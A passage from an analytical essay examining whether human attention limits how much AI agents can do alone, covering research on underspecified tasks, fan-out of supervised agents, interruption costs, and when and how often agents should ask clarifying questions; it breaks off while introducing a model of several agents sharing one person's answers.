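Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user's time. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and completed 25.6 percentage points more of the work than it had without asking. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and completed 16.7 points more. Telling it that the user was busy therefore cut the number of questions by more than half and kept about two-thirds of the benefit.

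Strict scoring may also exaggerate the harm from leaving out details. One of the original instructions asks for sky-blue header cells and gives the exact colour code. If someone deletes the colour, a program that checks for this shade will fail an agent that chooses navy, though most managers would probably not care. The time zone in the sales report matters more because the wrong choice changes the numbers.

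### Research tasks inside AI companies

Benchmarks can't show how often gaps matter in ordinary work, so data from companies that use agents heavily are useful. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for an AI system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The claim therefore concerns work that somebody has already specified fairly well.

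OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents succeeded without help. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. If these estimates are right, a good deal of the progress on benchmarks carries over to real work, although agents still fail at most of the longer tasks.

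Some of the rise in measured autonomy may come from people getting better at choosing or specifying tasks, rather than from better agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. After months of practice, they may have learned which requests an agent can finish alone, or how to write requests with fewer gaps.

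The rates also vary greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Underspecification doesn't explain this pattern very well, because it's usually possible to test whether code runs a model correctly and how fast. This suggests that many of those coding tasks are just hard.

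Underspecification better describes some other kinds of research. Infobae relays complaints from OpenAI researchers that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close review. The researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. In these conversations, the researchers were working out with the agent what to try, so they couldn't have given it a perfect instruction at the start.

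#### Minutes at work, hours on the benchmark

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that company data contradict the usual picture of agents' abilities. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours. For the same success rate in real work, Naam finds task lengths of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also uses a general index of AI capability to estimate how newer models would do on METR's benchmark. The estimated task lengths are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

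Several things contribute to these large ratios. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam estimates that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. If experts are ten times faster, everything else accounts for only a factor of three or four. The comparison also relies on an extrapolation from another index, because METR's own measurements become unreliable at these task lengths.

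Naam had also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, and the factor of 33 remained after that adjustment. If the adjustment was roughly right, ambiguous requests can't be the main reason for the gap. However, an adjustment like this could easily miss requests that look clear but leave something out, such as the one for the sales report.

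Demanding a higher success rate also shortens the horizon a great deal. Epoch AI worked this out for the best models of early 2025, which had a horizon of about one hour at 50%. On METR's fitted curve, the odds of success were roughly

odds = horizon ÷ length of task.

The odds of success on a 15-minute task are then four to one, or 80%. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take less than a minute. METR has too little data at such high success rates to trust that figure, but the example shows how an agent can look autonomous in a test and still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised, even with perfect instructions.

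Missing context is a further cause, and it overlaps with underspecification. Epoch AI gives the example of an email to one of its researchers about a possible job. To answer it, an AI would need to know the researcher's schedule and whether he was interested in the job. He could give the AI access to his calendar, but he might have to tell it whether he was interested, because the AI could not learn that by getting better at writing emails.

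### How far the first premise holds

LHAW provides good evidence that missing information can make capable agents fail, since the same agents usually succeed with the full instructions. The first premise is correct to that extent. But LHAW removed the information deliberately, so its results can't be used to estimate how often people omit something important from their own requests.

The bottleneck argument also depends on missing information limiting agents more than their own shortcomings do, and the evidence for this is much weaker. METR's reviewers found poor work on clear tasks, and OpenAI's agents fail most often at a kind of programming that people can usually specify and test. In such work, a better model would probably help more than another hour of somebody's attention. The sales report supports the argument better, because an agent can already do all the work it requires and lacks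 only the knowledge of what the manager wants.

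## How many agents one person can attend to

If the manager of the online shop can settle the time zone in a few minutes, they could attend to other agents while the first one works. The number of agents they can handle depends on how long each one can work alone and how much time the manager spends each time they return to it. Robotics researchers described this relationship in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to operate several robots at once.

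### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), start from what happens to a robot when nobody attends to it. Their simplest example drives in whatever direction the user chooses until it meets a tree or a rock, and then it stops. Its neglect time is how long it works acceptably well without attention. Its interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep usefully at work at the same time:

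fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can serve while the first works alone, and the 1 is the first robot.

The formula also applies to AI agents. If an agent works usefully for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the person can attend to five others during those 20 minutes, for a fan-out of six. If a newer agent works alone for 40 minutes but leaves so much to read that it then needs 10 minutes of attention, fan-out falls to five. Longer runs raise fan-out only if they increase neglect time by a larger factor than interaction time.

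Fan-out, however, measures the number of agents, not the work they get done. A person who needs 4 minutes per stop can deal with 15 stops an hour, however many agents there are. If the agents became twice as fast, they would reach their next stop after 10 minutes instead of 20, and fan-out would fall from 6 to 3.5, but the person would still get the same amount of work from them each hour. Olsen and Goodrich describe the reverse case, in which slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but makes it worse at reaching its destination. The work a person gets from an hour of attention depends on how much useful work an agent does between stops, so an agent that does twice as much, and needs no more attention each time, doubles it.

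Neglect time and interaction time also affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic and then reasons alone for a long time. Writing the instructions could take so much effort that the person would end up worse off. Detailed briefs for AI agents involve the same trade-off. A brief that prevents three questions may take longer to write than answering them would.

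Typing an answer is usually a small part of interaction time. The person first has to choose which robot to serve, understand its situation and decide what it should do. Olsen and Goodrich think understanding the situation is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They also expect choosing and understanding to take longer as the number of robots grows. An agent that needs 4 minutes when it is the only one may therefore need more when it is one of six.

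### Waiting and lost awareness

The formula describes an ideal operator. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that it assumes that no queues form, that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and that the operator always attends to the right one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, relax these assumptions by adding waiting time:

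fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the agents in the first example waited an average of 4 minutes before the person turned to them, fan-out would fall from 6 to 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Operators' failure to notice problems caused 63% of the drones' waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. In the busier session, accounting for waiting reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the software. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.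 Only three people used each version, so comparisons between versions are rough.

The corrected formula is conservative by design. It counts the time a vehicle waits in a queue as time that takes up the operator's attention, even though the operator is serving another vehicle then. Waiting is also more dangerous for a drone, which may fly into a threat, than for an agent that has paused halfway through a sales report. The manager could start 20 reports and let most of them wait, but would not answer the agents any faster than before.

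A person can't spend every minute serving agents. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each agent has 20 minutes of neglect time and 4 minutes of interaction time, six agents would keep a person busy all the time and four would keep them busy two-thirds of the time, so four is more realistic.

### Amdahl's law

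Human attention can limit the speed of a single task too. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time that must remain human work, and s is the agent's speed on the rest, as a multiple of a person's. Suppose a ten-hour task includes one hour of decisions that only a person can make. If an agent does the other nine hours of work nine times as fast as a person, that work takes one hour. The whole task then takes two hours, so it is done five times as fast. Even if the agent took no time, the human hour would remain, so the task can never be done more than ten times as fast.

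Osmani applies the law to programming with agents, where human judgement is the part that more agents can't speed up. Extra agents only lengthen the queue of work waiting for it. Attention clearly limits what agents deliver here, provided that the human hour can't be shortened. If better records or a better question cut it to half an hour, the maximum speed-up would double to 20. Osmani suggests that agents should prove the routine parts of their work with tests or screenshots, so that people spend time only on what needs judgement.

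He also advises people to let finished work pile up and review several agents' results in one sitting, because they have to rebuild the context from scratch each time they return. This reduces interaction time but makes the waits longer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes to switch between tasks, which psychologists and computer scientists studied long before people used AI agents.

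### What interruptions cost

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a human resources manager catching up on email. Each participant answered three sets of 12 messages. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. The supervisor asked about human resources in one set and about unrelated matters, such as food for a company party, in the other.

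The participants worked faster when they were interrupted. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, they took between 20 and 21 minutes in the two interrupted sets, compared with 22.8 minutes undisturbed. Whether the questions were on the same topic as the emails made no detectable difference to speed. Interrupted participants made no more errors, though their messages were slightly shorter. But they rated their stress at above 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions, and reported more frustration and effort. The researchers suggest that people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose.

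These results suggest that an agent's questions may burden a person more through stress than through lost time. However, the emails were short and participants could look up the answers on a fact sheet, so they had little to remember from one message to the next. A manager interrupted halfway through a budget could lose track of more. In contrast, a working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), reports that interruptions made tasks take longer but didn't affect stress.

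Answering an agent's question may also make it harder for the person to concentrate on whatever they do next. The management scholar Sophie Leroy introduced the term "attention residue" in 2009 for thoughts about one task that persist after someone has moved on to another. If the manager answers the question about the time zone and goes straight back to the meeting, they may still be wondering whether the advertising figures use New York time as well.

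#### The 23-minute figure

The common claim that it takes 23 minutes to regain focus after an interruption comes from field research that Gloria Mark, who coauthored the email experiment, described in a separate interview with Gallup. Her team followed 36 office workers for three days each and timed everything they did. The workers resumed 82% of their interrupted work on the same day, after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average, and typically did about two other tasks in between.

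The figure therefore measures how long the work waited, including the time people spent on other things. It doesn't measure how long they took to regain concentration once they returned, which could have been much less. It still matters for agents, because a person who leaves an agent's question to take a phone call may also do other things before coming back to it.

The same research offers some evidence against a very low limit on the number of agents. The workers dealt with an average of 12 projects or areas of work a day, and *No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) also found that fragmented work was common among the 24 information workers observed. People can evidently keep more than three things going in a day. Agents may be harder to manage than colleagues, though, because they work so fast that they are more likely to return with another question ten minutes later.

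### "AI brain fry"

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by the consultancy BCG. It uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it.

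Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 19% more information overload. Workers felt more productive with up to three AI tools, but reported much lower productivity with four or more.

The survey counted tools, and one tool can run many agents, so this pattern does not establish a fan-out limit of three. Respondents also judged their own productivity, and those with the most demanding jobs may use more tools. The brain fry question was about fatigue that results from AI, so respondents had to judge the cause themselves. The researchers also found less brain fry where managers provided training and support, and Axios notes that using AI to replace routine work can reduce it.

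According to ITPro, brain fry affected 26% of people in marketing and 18% in software engineering, but only about 9% of managers and leaders. Managers may be less affected because they are used to supervising others or because they use AI less. If supervision is a skill people can learn, some of today's strain could be due to inexperience.

People who run agents tend to say they can manage only a few at once. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises companies on the future of work, told The Irish Times that he has learnt to run no more than two or three at a time. His limit is close to Osmani's low single digit and somewhat below the five sessions an OpenAI engineer described. These are personal accounts, not measurements, and they omit most of the formula's inputs, such as how long each agent works before it stops.

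### Whether better interfaces raise the limit

Someone may be able to manage only three agents because their tools for keeping track of them are poor. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) test this possibility for programmers. They first interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Participants most commonly ran three sessions at a time, although one had delegated small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

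The interviews suggest that people supervising coding agents lose track of them, as drone operators do. Participants often missed an agent's request for clarification and later found the agent stuck waiting for a reply. One participant, who ran five or six agents at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". His experience supports the bottleneck argument more directly than the engineers' complaints about reading code, since agents' questions took up a good part of his attention.

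ParallelPilot is a set of tools that runs alongside ordinary coding agents. It identifies tasks that can run at the same time without interfering with each other, keeps summaries of what each agent has done, and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Long and colleagues tested it with 16 developers and researchers from the same company, nearly all of whom said they were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each participant had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes for six comparable tasks in another project without it.

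| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Participants completed tasks 63% faster with the new tools and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. The true gain could be larger, since 14 of the 16 finished all six tasks and had nothing left to do. But they didn't report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in either.

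The experiment also left out much of what makes agents demanding. All but one of the tasks in each project came with explicit requirements, the exception being a task that needed a product or policy decision, and nobody had to review or merge the code. ParallelPilot mainly made it easier to see which agent needed help and what it had been doing. In Olsen and Goodrich's terms, it reduced the effort of choosing an agent and understanding its situation, but it did much less to help people decide what they wanted.

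More help from software can make supervision worse. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones and took longer to respond to problems. A dashboard for agents could have the same effect if it encouraged people to keep rearranging their work.

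### How far the third premise holds

Nothing in this research contradicts the third premise, that a person's attention doesn't grow with the number or length of agent runs. ParallelPilot shows that people can use their attention better, and a gain of 63% from a first attempt suggests that poor tools are part of the reason for the current limits of two or three agents. But people still have to make decisions with any interface, and decisions about what they want are the hardest part to speed up.

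The number of agents one person can attend to depends as much on the time each agent needs as on the time the person has, so the premise doesn't imply a particular number. An agent that worked for ten hours and then needed five minutes of the person's time to settle one question would have a fan-out of 121. If the person also had to spend an hour checking the result, fan-out would drop to about ten. Attention would still be scarce, but mostly because of checking, so answering the agents' questions faster would hardly help.

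## When a question is worth the interruption, and how many to allow

Even a single agent can ask its manager questions that aren't worth the interruption. Asking about the font of a sales report during a meeting takes attention for something that hardly matters, but an agent that never asks about the time zone may spend hours on totals nobody can use. To decide well whether to ask, the agent has to compare how much the answer would improve the result with how much the interruption would disrupt the person.

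### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out this comparison for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It could then create the appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

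Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the outcomes have these values, invented here for illustration:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Create the appointment | 100 | 20 |
| Ask | 90 | 80 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 100 |

Asking is the best choice when LookOut is unsure whether the user wants an appointment, because it avoids the worst outcomes. It is never the best choice in hindsight, since the user would have preferred LookOut to either create the appointment or leave them alone, without asking. With these values, LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 29%, create the appointment if it is above 86%, and ask in between.

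These thresholds depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in other work. If, for such a user, an unwanted question were worth only 50 and an unwanted appointment 0, LookOut should ask only when the probability was between 50% and 83%.

A program can also wait for a better moment. In Horvitz's studies, people wanted more time with a long email than with a short one before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when the email was long. It withdrew a question if the user ignored it for a while.

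### The value of an answer

An agent that has been told to write a sales report can't sensibly do nothing, so it has to choose between guessing and asking. Horvitz's rule then amounts to asking whenever the value of information exceeds the attention cost. The value of information is the expected improvement in the result from learning something before acting. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it as

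value of a question = expected result with the answer − expected result without it,

where the agent does the best it can with what it knows in each case.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the manager wants New York time and a 30% chance of Los Angeles time. A report in the right time zone is worth 100 points to the manager, and one in the wrong time zone is worth 20. If the agent guesses New York, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 points. If it asks, the value is 100. Asking therefore adds 24 points, the 30% chance of a wrong guess times the 80 points that a wrong guess would lose. If the interruption does less than 24 points of harm to the manager, the agent should ask.

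The value changes a great deal with the probabilities and the stakes:

| Chance that the best guess is wrong | Value if right | Value if wrong | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 24 |
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 5% | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 30% | 100 | 90 | 3 |
| 5% | 100 | −500 | 30 |

A choice of font belongs in the fourth row. The agent may have little idea which font the manager prefers, but a wrong guess would do little harm. The last row might describe a report that goes straight to investors. Here the agent should ask even though it is 95% sure, because a mistake would do so much harm.

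A cautious alternative can make a question less valuable. If the agent shows the daily totals in both time zones, the report may be a little cluttered but still worth 90 whichever zone the manager wants. The question then adds only 10. LookOut did something similar when it couldn't determine a meeting's exact time from an email: it opened the user's calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

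The burden on the person's attention is harder to quantify because it depends on circumstances the agent usually can't observe. The same question might count for 5 points between two meetings and 40 during a difficult negotiation, and for even more if other agents are waiting for the same person.

### Prices and budgets

There are two simple ways to make an agent take account of the person's attention. One is to put a price on it. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, write this as

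U = R − λ × A

where R is the reward, meaning how well the task went, and A is the attention cost of all the agent's questions. The price λ (lambda) is how much reward the user would give up to save one unit of attention. An agent that maximises U asks every question that is worth more than it costs, whether that means none or ten.

The other way is to set an interaction budget, which limits the number of interruptions, or the total attention they require, for a task or time period. An agent with a budget of two questions can't ask a third, however valuable it would be.

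Suppose the sales report raises three possible questions, worth 24, 15 and 6 points, and each takes 10 points of attention. If the agent asks only questions worth more than the attention they take, it asks the first two. With a limit of two questions, it asks the same two, provided it can tell which are worth the most. Any threshold between 6 and 15 points would also select those two, so for a single task of a known kind it makes little difference whether the manager sets a threshold or limits the number of questions.

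Setting a minimum value for questions and limiting their number can lead the agent to ask different questions when tasks differ. Suppose the manager also orders a customer survey, with questions worth 40, 30 and 20, and a repeat of last month's report, with questions worth 3 and 1. With a minimum value of 10, the agent asks all three questions about the survey and none about the repeat. A limit of two questions per task blocks the survey question worth 20. It also permits both questions about the repeat, which an agent may ask if it treats the limit as a quota to fill.

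An agent with a budget of five questions across all three tasks would ask the same five as it would with a threshold of 10, but only if it knew in advance how many good questions each task would raise. An agent with one question left may face one worth 12 now and another worth 24 an hour later. With the threshold it would ask both, but with the budget it has to guess whether to save its last question.

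Despite these problems, budgets have a practical advantage. An agent that asks whenever a question's estimated value exceeds a threshold will ask far too many questions if it overestimates them all. A budget caps the number, so the manager knows the maximum before leaving for the meeting.

### What a small budget loses

Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse agents perform when limited to one, two or three questions. They tested eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks involving a shop, an airline, a telephone company and online shopping. An AI model played the customer, who began with a vague request such as "Find me milks & creams" and revealed further details only when asked. Exchanges that company policy requires, such as identity checks, didn't count towards the limit.

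The table shows the averages. The reward is the benchmark's own score, out of 100, and a message counts as one question even if it contains several.

| Budget | Questions asked | Reward | Share of the gain from asking | Attention cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0 | 35.4 | 0% | 100% |
| One | 0.84 | 42.3 | 49% | 73% |
| Two | 1.45 | 45.4 | 71% | 52% |
| Three | 1.90 | 46.6 | 80% | 36% |
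| No limit | 2.84 | 49.4 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the budgets keep 86% to 94% of the reward. These figures make the budgets look better than they are, because agents that ask nothing already earn 72% of that reward. Asking adds 14 points to the reward, and a budget of one question loses half of that gain.

Still, the first question was clearly the most valuable. The figures imply that a limit of one question gained about 6 points of reward per unit of attention. Raising the limit to two added about 3 points per extra unit, and raising it further or removing it added a little under 2. So a user who would give up 4 points of reward to save a unit of attention should allow one question, and a user who would give up only one point shouldn't set a limit.

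Merely telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention that questions required by 16%. The savings from budgets also shrink when the customer's other work is counted. Conversations included more than three compulsory exchanges on average, and if each counts as one unit of attention, a budget of one question saves 38% instead of 73%.

#### Where one limit doesn't suit every task

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. In online shopping, allowing one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, probably because a shopper can state a size, a colour and a maximum price in a single reply. It kept only about a third in the shop's customer service and at the telephone company, and about a fifth at the airline, although the airline estimate is very uncertain.

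Models also differ in how much they gain from asking questions. On the telephone company's tasks, with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When each unit of attention used took 3 points off the score, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one. But choosing a separate limit for each model improved the overall result by less than one point, so a common limit did little harm on average.

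The limits worked worse for research. In a separate test, agents had to identify something from vague clues while the simulated user had 2 to 20 more clues. Budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points. With the same 3-point penalty, agents did no better with a budget than without one.

### Some questions cost more than others

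A budget that counts messages doesn't distinguish clear questions from confusing ones, and it gives agents a reason to pack several questions into one message. With a budget of one, the agents sent 0.84 messages per conversation, but these contained 1.74 separate questions.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored each message for its demands on the user:

attention cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

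An AI judge rated reading effort and avoidability from 0 to 1 each, so a message counts as between 1 and 3 units. A question had low avoidability only if the task needed the answer, the customer could supply it, and the agent could not find it in the conversation or with its tools. Asking a shopper for their size would rate low on avoidability, but asking for a price shown on the product page would not.

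To check the formula, two people compared 60 pairs of conversations, with the same number of questions in both conversations of a pair. Leaving out ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. Nearly all of this agreement came from avoidability. Reading effort alone predicted their choices little better than chance, but it varied so little within the pairs that the test could easily have missed an effect.

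This suggests that pointless questions annoy people more than long ones do. But the two judges only read the conversations, and the score covers only the message itself, not the time a manager needs to recall what the report was for or the disruption of the meeting, which may well be the largest part of the burden.

Agents can avoid some pointless questions by keeping better records. In another version of the experiment, the agent kept the customer's earlier answers word for word and checked each new question against them. This reduced the demand on the customer's attention by a further 13% and lowered the reward by less than one point. But in online shopping, the check blocked some useful questions, because the agent sometimes treated the shopper's waist size as known after seeing the available sizes on a product page.

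### How much one question can recover

The value of a question also depends on how well the agent asks it. Pranav M R and colleagues tested this with requests for images. They took detailed descriptions of 78 photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description before writing its own description of the image. They tested the model both in its original form and after training that rewarded it for recovering hidden details.

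Without asking any questions, both versions of the assistant guessed about 14% of the hidden details. When they could ask one question per hidden detail, the original version recovered 27.7% and the trained version 78.2%. Each question added about an eighth of a detail for the original and about two-thirds for the trained version. The users and the number of questions were the same, so the whole difference came from the assistant's skill.

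Knowing when to stop asking was harder. When the trained assistant could decide when to stop, it asked roughly two fewer questions on average and recovered less, even though the simulated user would have kept answering.

The researchers then tried both versions with 76 real people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered up to 15 questions one at a time, stopping whenever they liked.

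| Average per image | Original assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the whole exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

With the trained assistant, participants answered over 40% fewer questions, took 18% less time and got images slightly closer to the photograph. They also read and wrote more, because the questions and answers were longer. A budget that counted only questions would therefore overstate how much effort the assistant saved.

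These participants had an easier job than the manager of the online shop. They could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew the answer, and they had no other work to return to. Someone who is still deciding what they want might find the longer questions much more demanding.

### When the answer arrives

An answer can lose value while the agent works, because the agent may already have built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* with 84 of the shortened tasks from LHAW, the experiment in which researchers deleted information from instructions. Instead of letting the agents ask questions, Gulati's team sent them the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally took.

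The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests using software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairing real programs.

| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (MCP-Atlas) | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input (MCP-Atlas) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal (SWE-Bench Pro) | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
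| Input (SWE-Bench Pro) | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint (SWE-Bench Pro) | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helped a lot when agents received it 10% of the way through a task, but hardly at all by halfway. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet but hadn't named the format. The agents chose the wrong one, and by the middle of the task most had built several steps on it. Information about inputs, such as which database table to use, lost its value more gradually. Agents can find some inputs by exploring, which makes an early answer less important.

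Gulati and colleagues' results don't support a general rule that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, although that is their conclusion. On SWE-Bench Pro, information about goals, inputs and constraints still raised the success rate by 12 to 25 percentage points when it arrived 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, only late answers about inputs did noticeably worse than no answer, and with 28 combinations of task and model the difference could be chance. On the third benchmark, a simulated software firm, agents failed so often that timing made little visible difference.

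The researchers explain the decline with a simple model:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on it)

If the time zone was worth 24 points at the start and half of the agent's work so far depends on it, the answer is now worth at most 12. The model assumes the agent can't undo its work. This is too pessimistic for the sales report, since the agent could probably regroup the orders by another time zone in a minute. Code is also fairly easy to change, which may be why late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro. The model would fit an email to investors much better, since the agent couldn't take it back once sent.

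Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 decide whether to ask questions in 300 attempts at the simulated firm's tasks, and told them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its attempts, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider these questions too late to help when the goal is missing. But supplying the goal early hadn't helped on these tasks, so the delay may have done little harm.

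An agent that asks at the start, before it has read the files that might answer its question, may interrupt the manager for nothing. For the sales report, a good moment to ask would be right after the agent has seen the timestamps and searched for a note on the time zone, but before it adds up any totals.

### When the agent misjudges its own chances

The main weakness of the value-of-information rule is that the agent has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose it is 95% sure of New York time, but its guesses at that confidence are right only 70% of the time. It will value the question at 4 points when the true value is 24. If the penalty for interrupting is 10 points, it will stay quiet and do 14 points worse on average than if it had asked. An underconfident agent will make the opposite mistake and interrupt the manager for answers it could have guessed.

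Zhang and colleagues had agents apply a version of the rule. Each agent listed up to five readings of the request, gave each a probability, and predicted how much a question would raise the probability of the likeliest reading. Among the questions that passed this check, the agents' estimates had no correlation with the value the AI judge gave each question. Three GPT models scored 4.5 points lower with the check and a budget than with the budget alone.

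This was one adaptation of the method, and a better one might succeed. It measured how unsure the agent was but not how much harm a wrong guess would do, so if the agent were equally unsure about the time zone and the font, it would rate both as equally worth asking about.

Estimating probabilities doesn't help with an interpretation the agent never considers. In the online-shopping tasks, each shopper had about seven unstated requirements, and agents that could ask unlimited questions learned only 31% of them. Asking fewer questions can't solve this problem. Agents may also fail to notice that they need help, which is a separate problem.

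As in LHAW, the simulated users make asking look easier than it is, because they always have an answer ready and never get tired. The results can also depend heavily on the instructions given to the simulated users. When Zhang and colleagues restored the benchmarks' original instructions for the simulated customer, unlimited asking required 47% less attention with GPT-6 Astra and 24% less with GPT-4.1. Nobody knows which version behaves more like real customers.

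Real people may also have less patience than simulated users. Pranav M R and colleagues programmed a simulated impatient user to answer about two-thirds of the questions it could receive. Their human participants could answer up to 15 questions per image, but half the time they stopped after three or fewer, even though they were paid and promised a bonus for good results. Some may have had little left to add, since their first requests were already quite detailed.

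### Fewer interruptions, but more valuable ones

The second premise of the bottleneck argument is that much of the missing information can come only from the person, and at moments nobody knows in advance. These experiments offer some evidence about the timing, but they can't show how much of the information only the person has, because the researchers decided that when they designed the tasks.

Agents often seem to need answers early or to need only a few messages to get them. In customer service, a single question brought half the gain from asking. On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal mattered most near the start, when the requester is probably still at their desk. For work like this, a manager who stayed for five minutes to answer questions could prevent many later interruptions. The premise that human attention limits autonomy holds better for details that turn up during the work, such as the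 time zone, and the SWE-Bench Pro results suggest that such answers can be useful until nearly the end.

The experiments also show that an agent can get much more from the same amount of human attention by asking better questions. A trained model recovered almost three times as many details as an untrained one with the same number of questions. This counts against the claim that attention limits agents more than capability does, since asking good questions is itself a capability.

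Better agents won't necessarily need less attention, though. In customer service, it made sense to allow more questions from the models that asked most efficiently, because their second and third questions were still worth the customer's time. If agents in general become better at asking, each minute of the manager's attention will help them more, and they may have more good questions than the manager has time to answer.

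## Dividing one person's answers among several agents

When several agents work for the same manager, even a question worth asking can do harm, because other agents have to wait while the manager answers it. Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of when each agent should ask and which question the manager should answer first.

### The model

Time passes in periods. Each agent has one task with one missing requirement, and may also have independent work, which doesn't depend on the requirement. In each period, the agent can search the records, do a unit of independent work or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on searching or working until the answer comes. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question per period. A task ends when the agent has the requirement and has done all the work.

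There are four costs:

- Delay: each unfinished task costs something in every period, and urgent tasks cost more.
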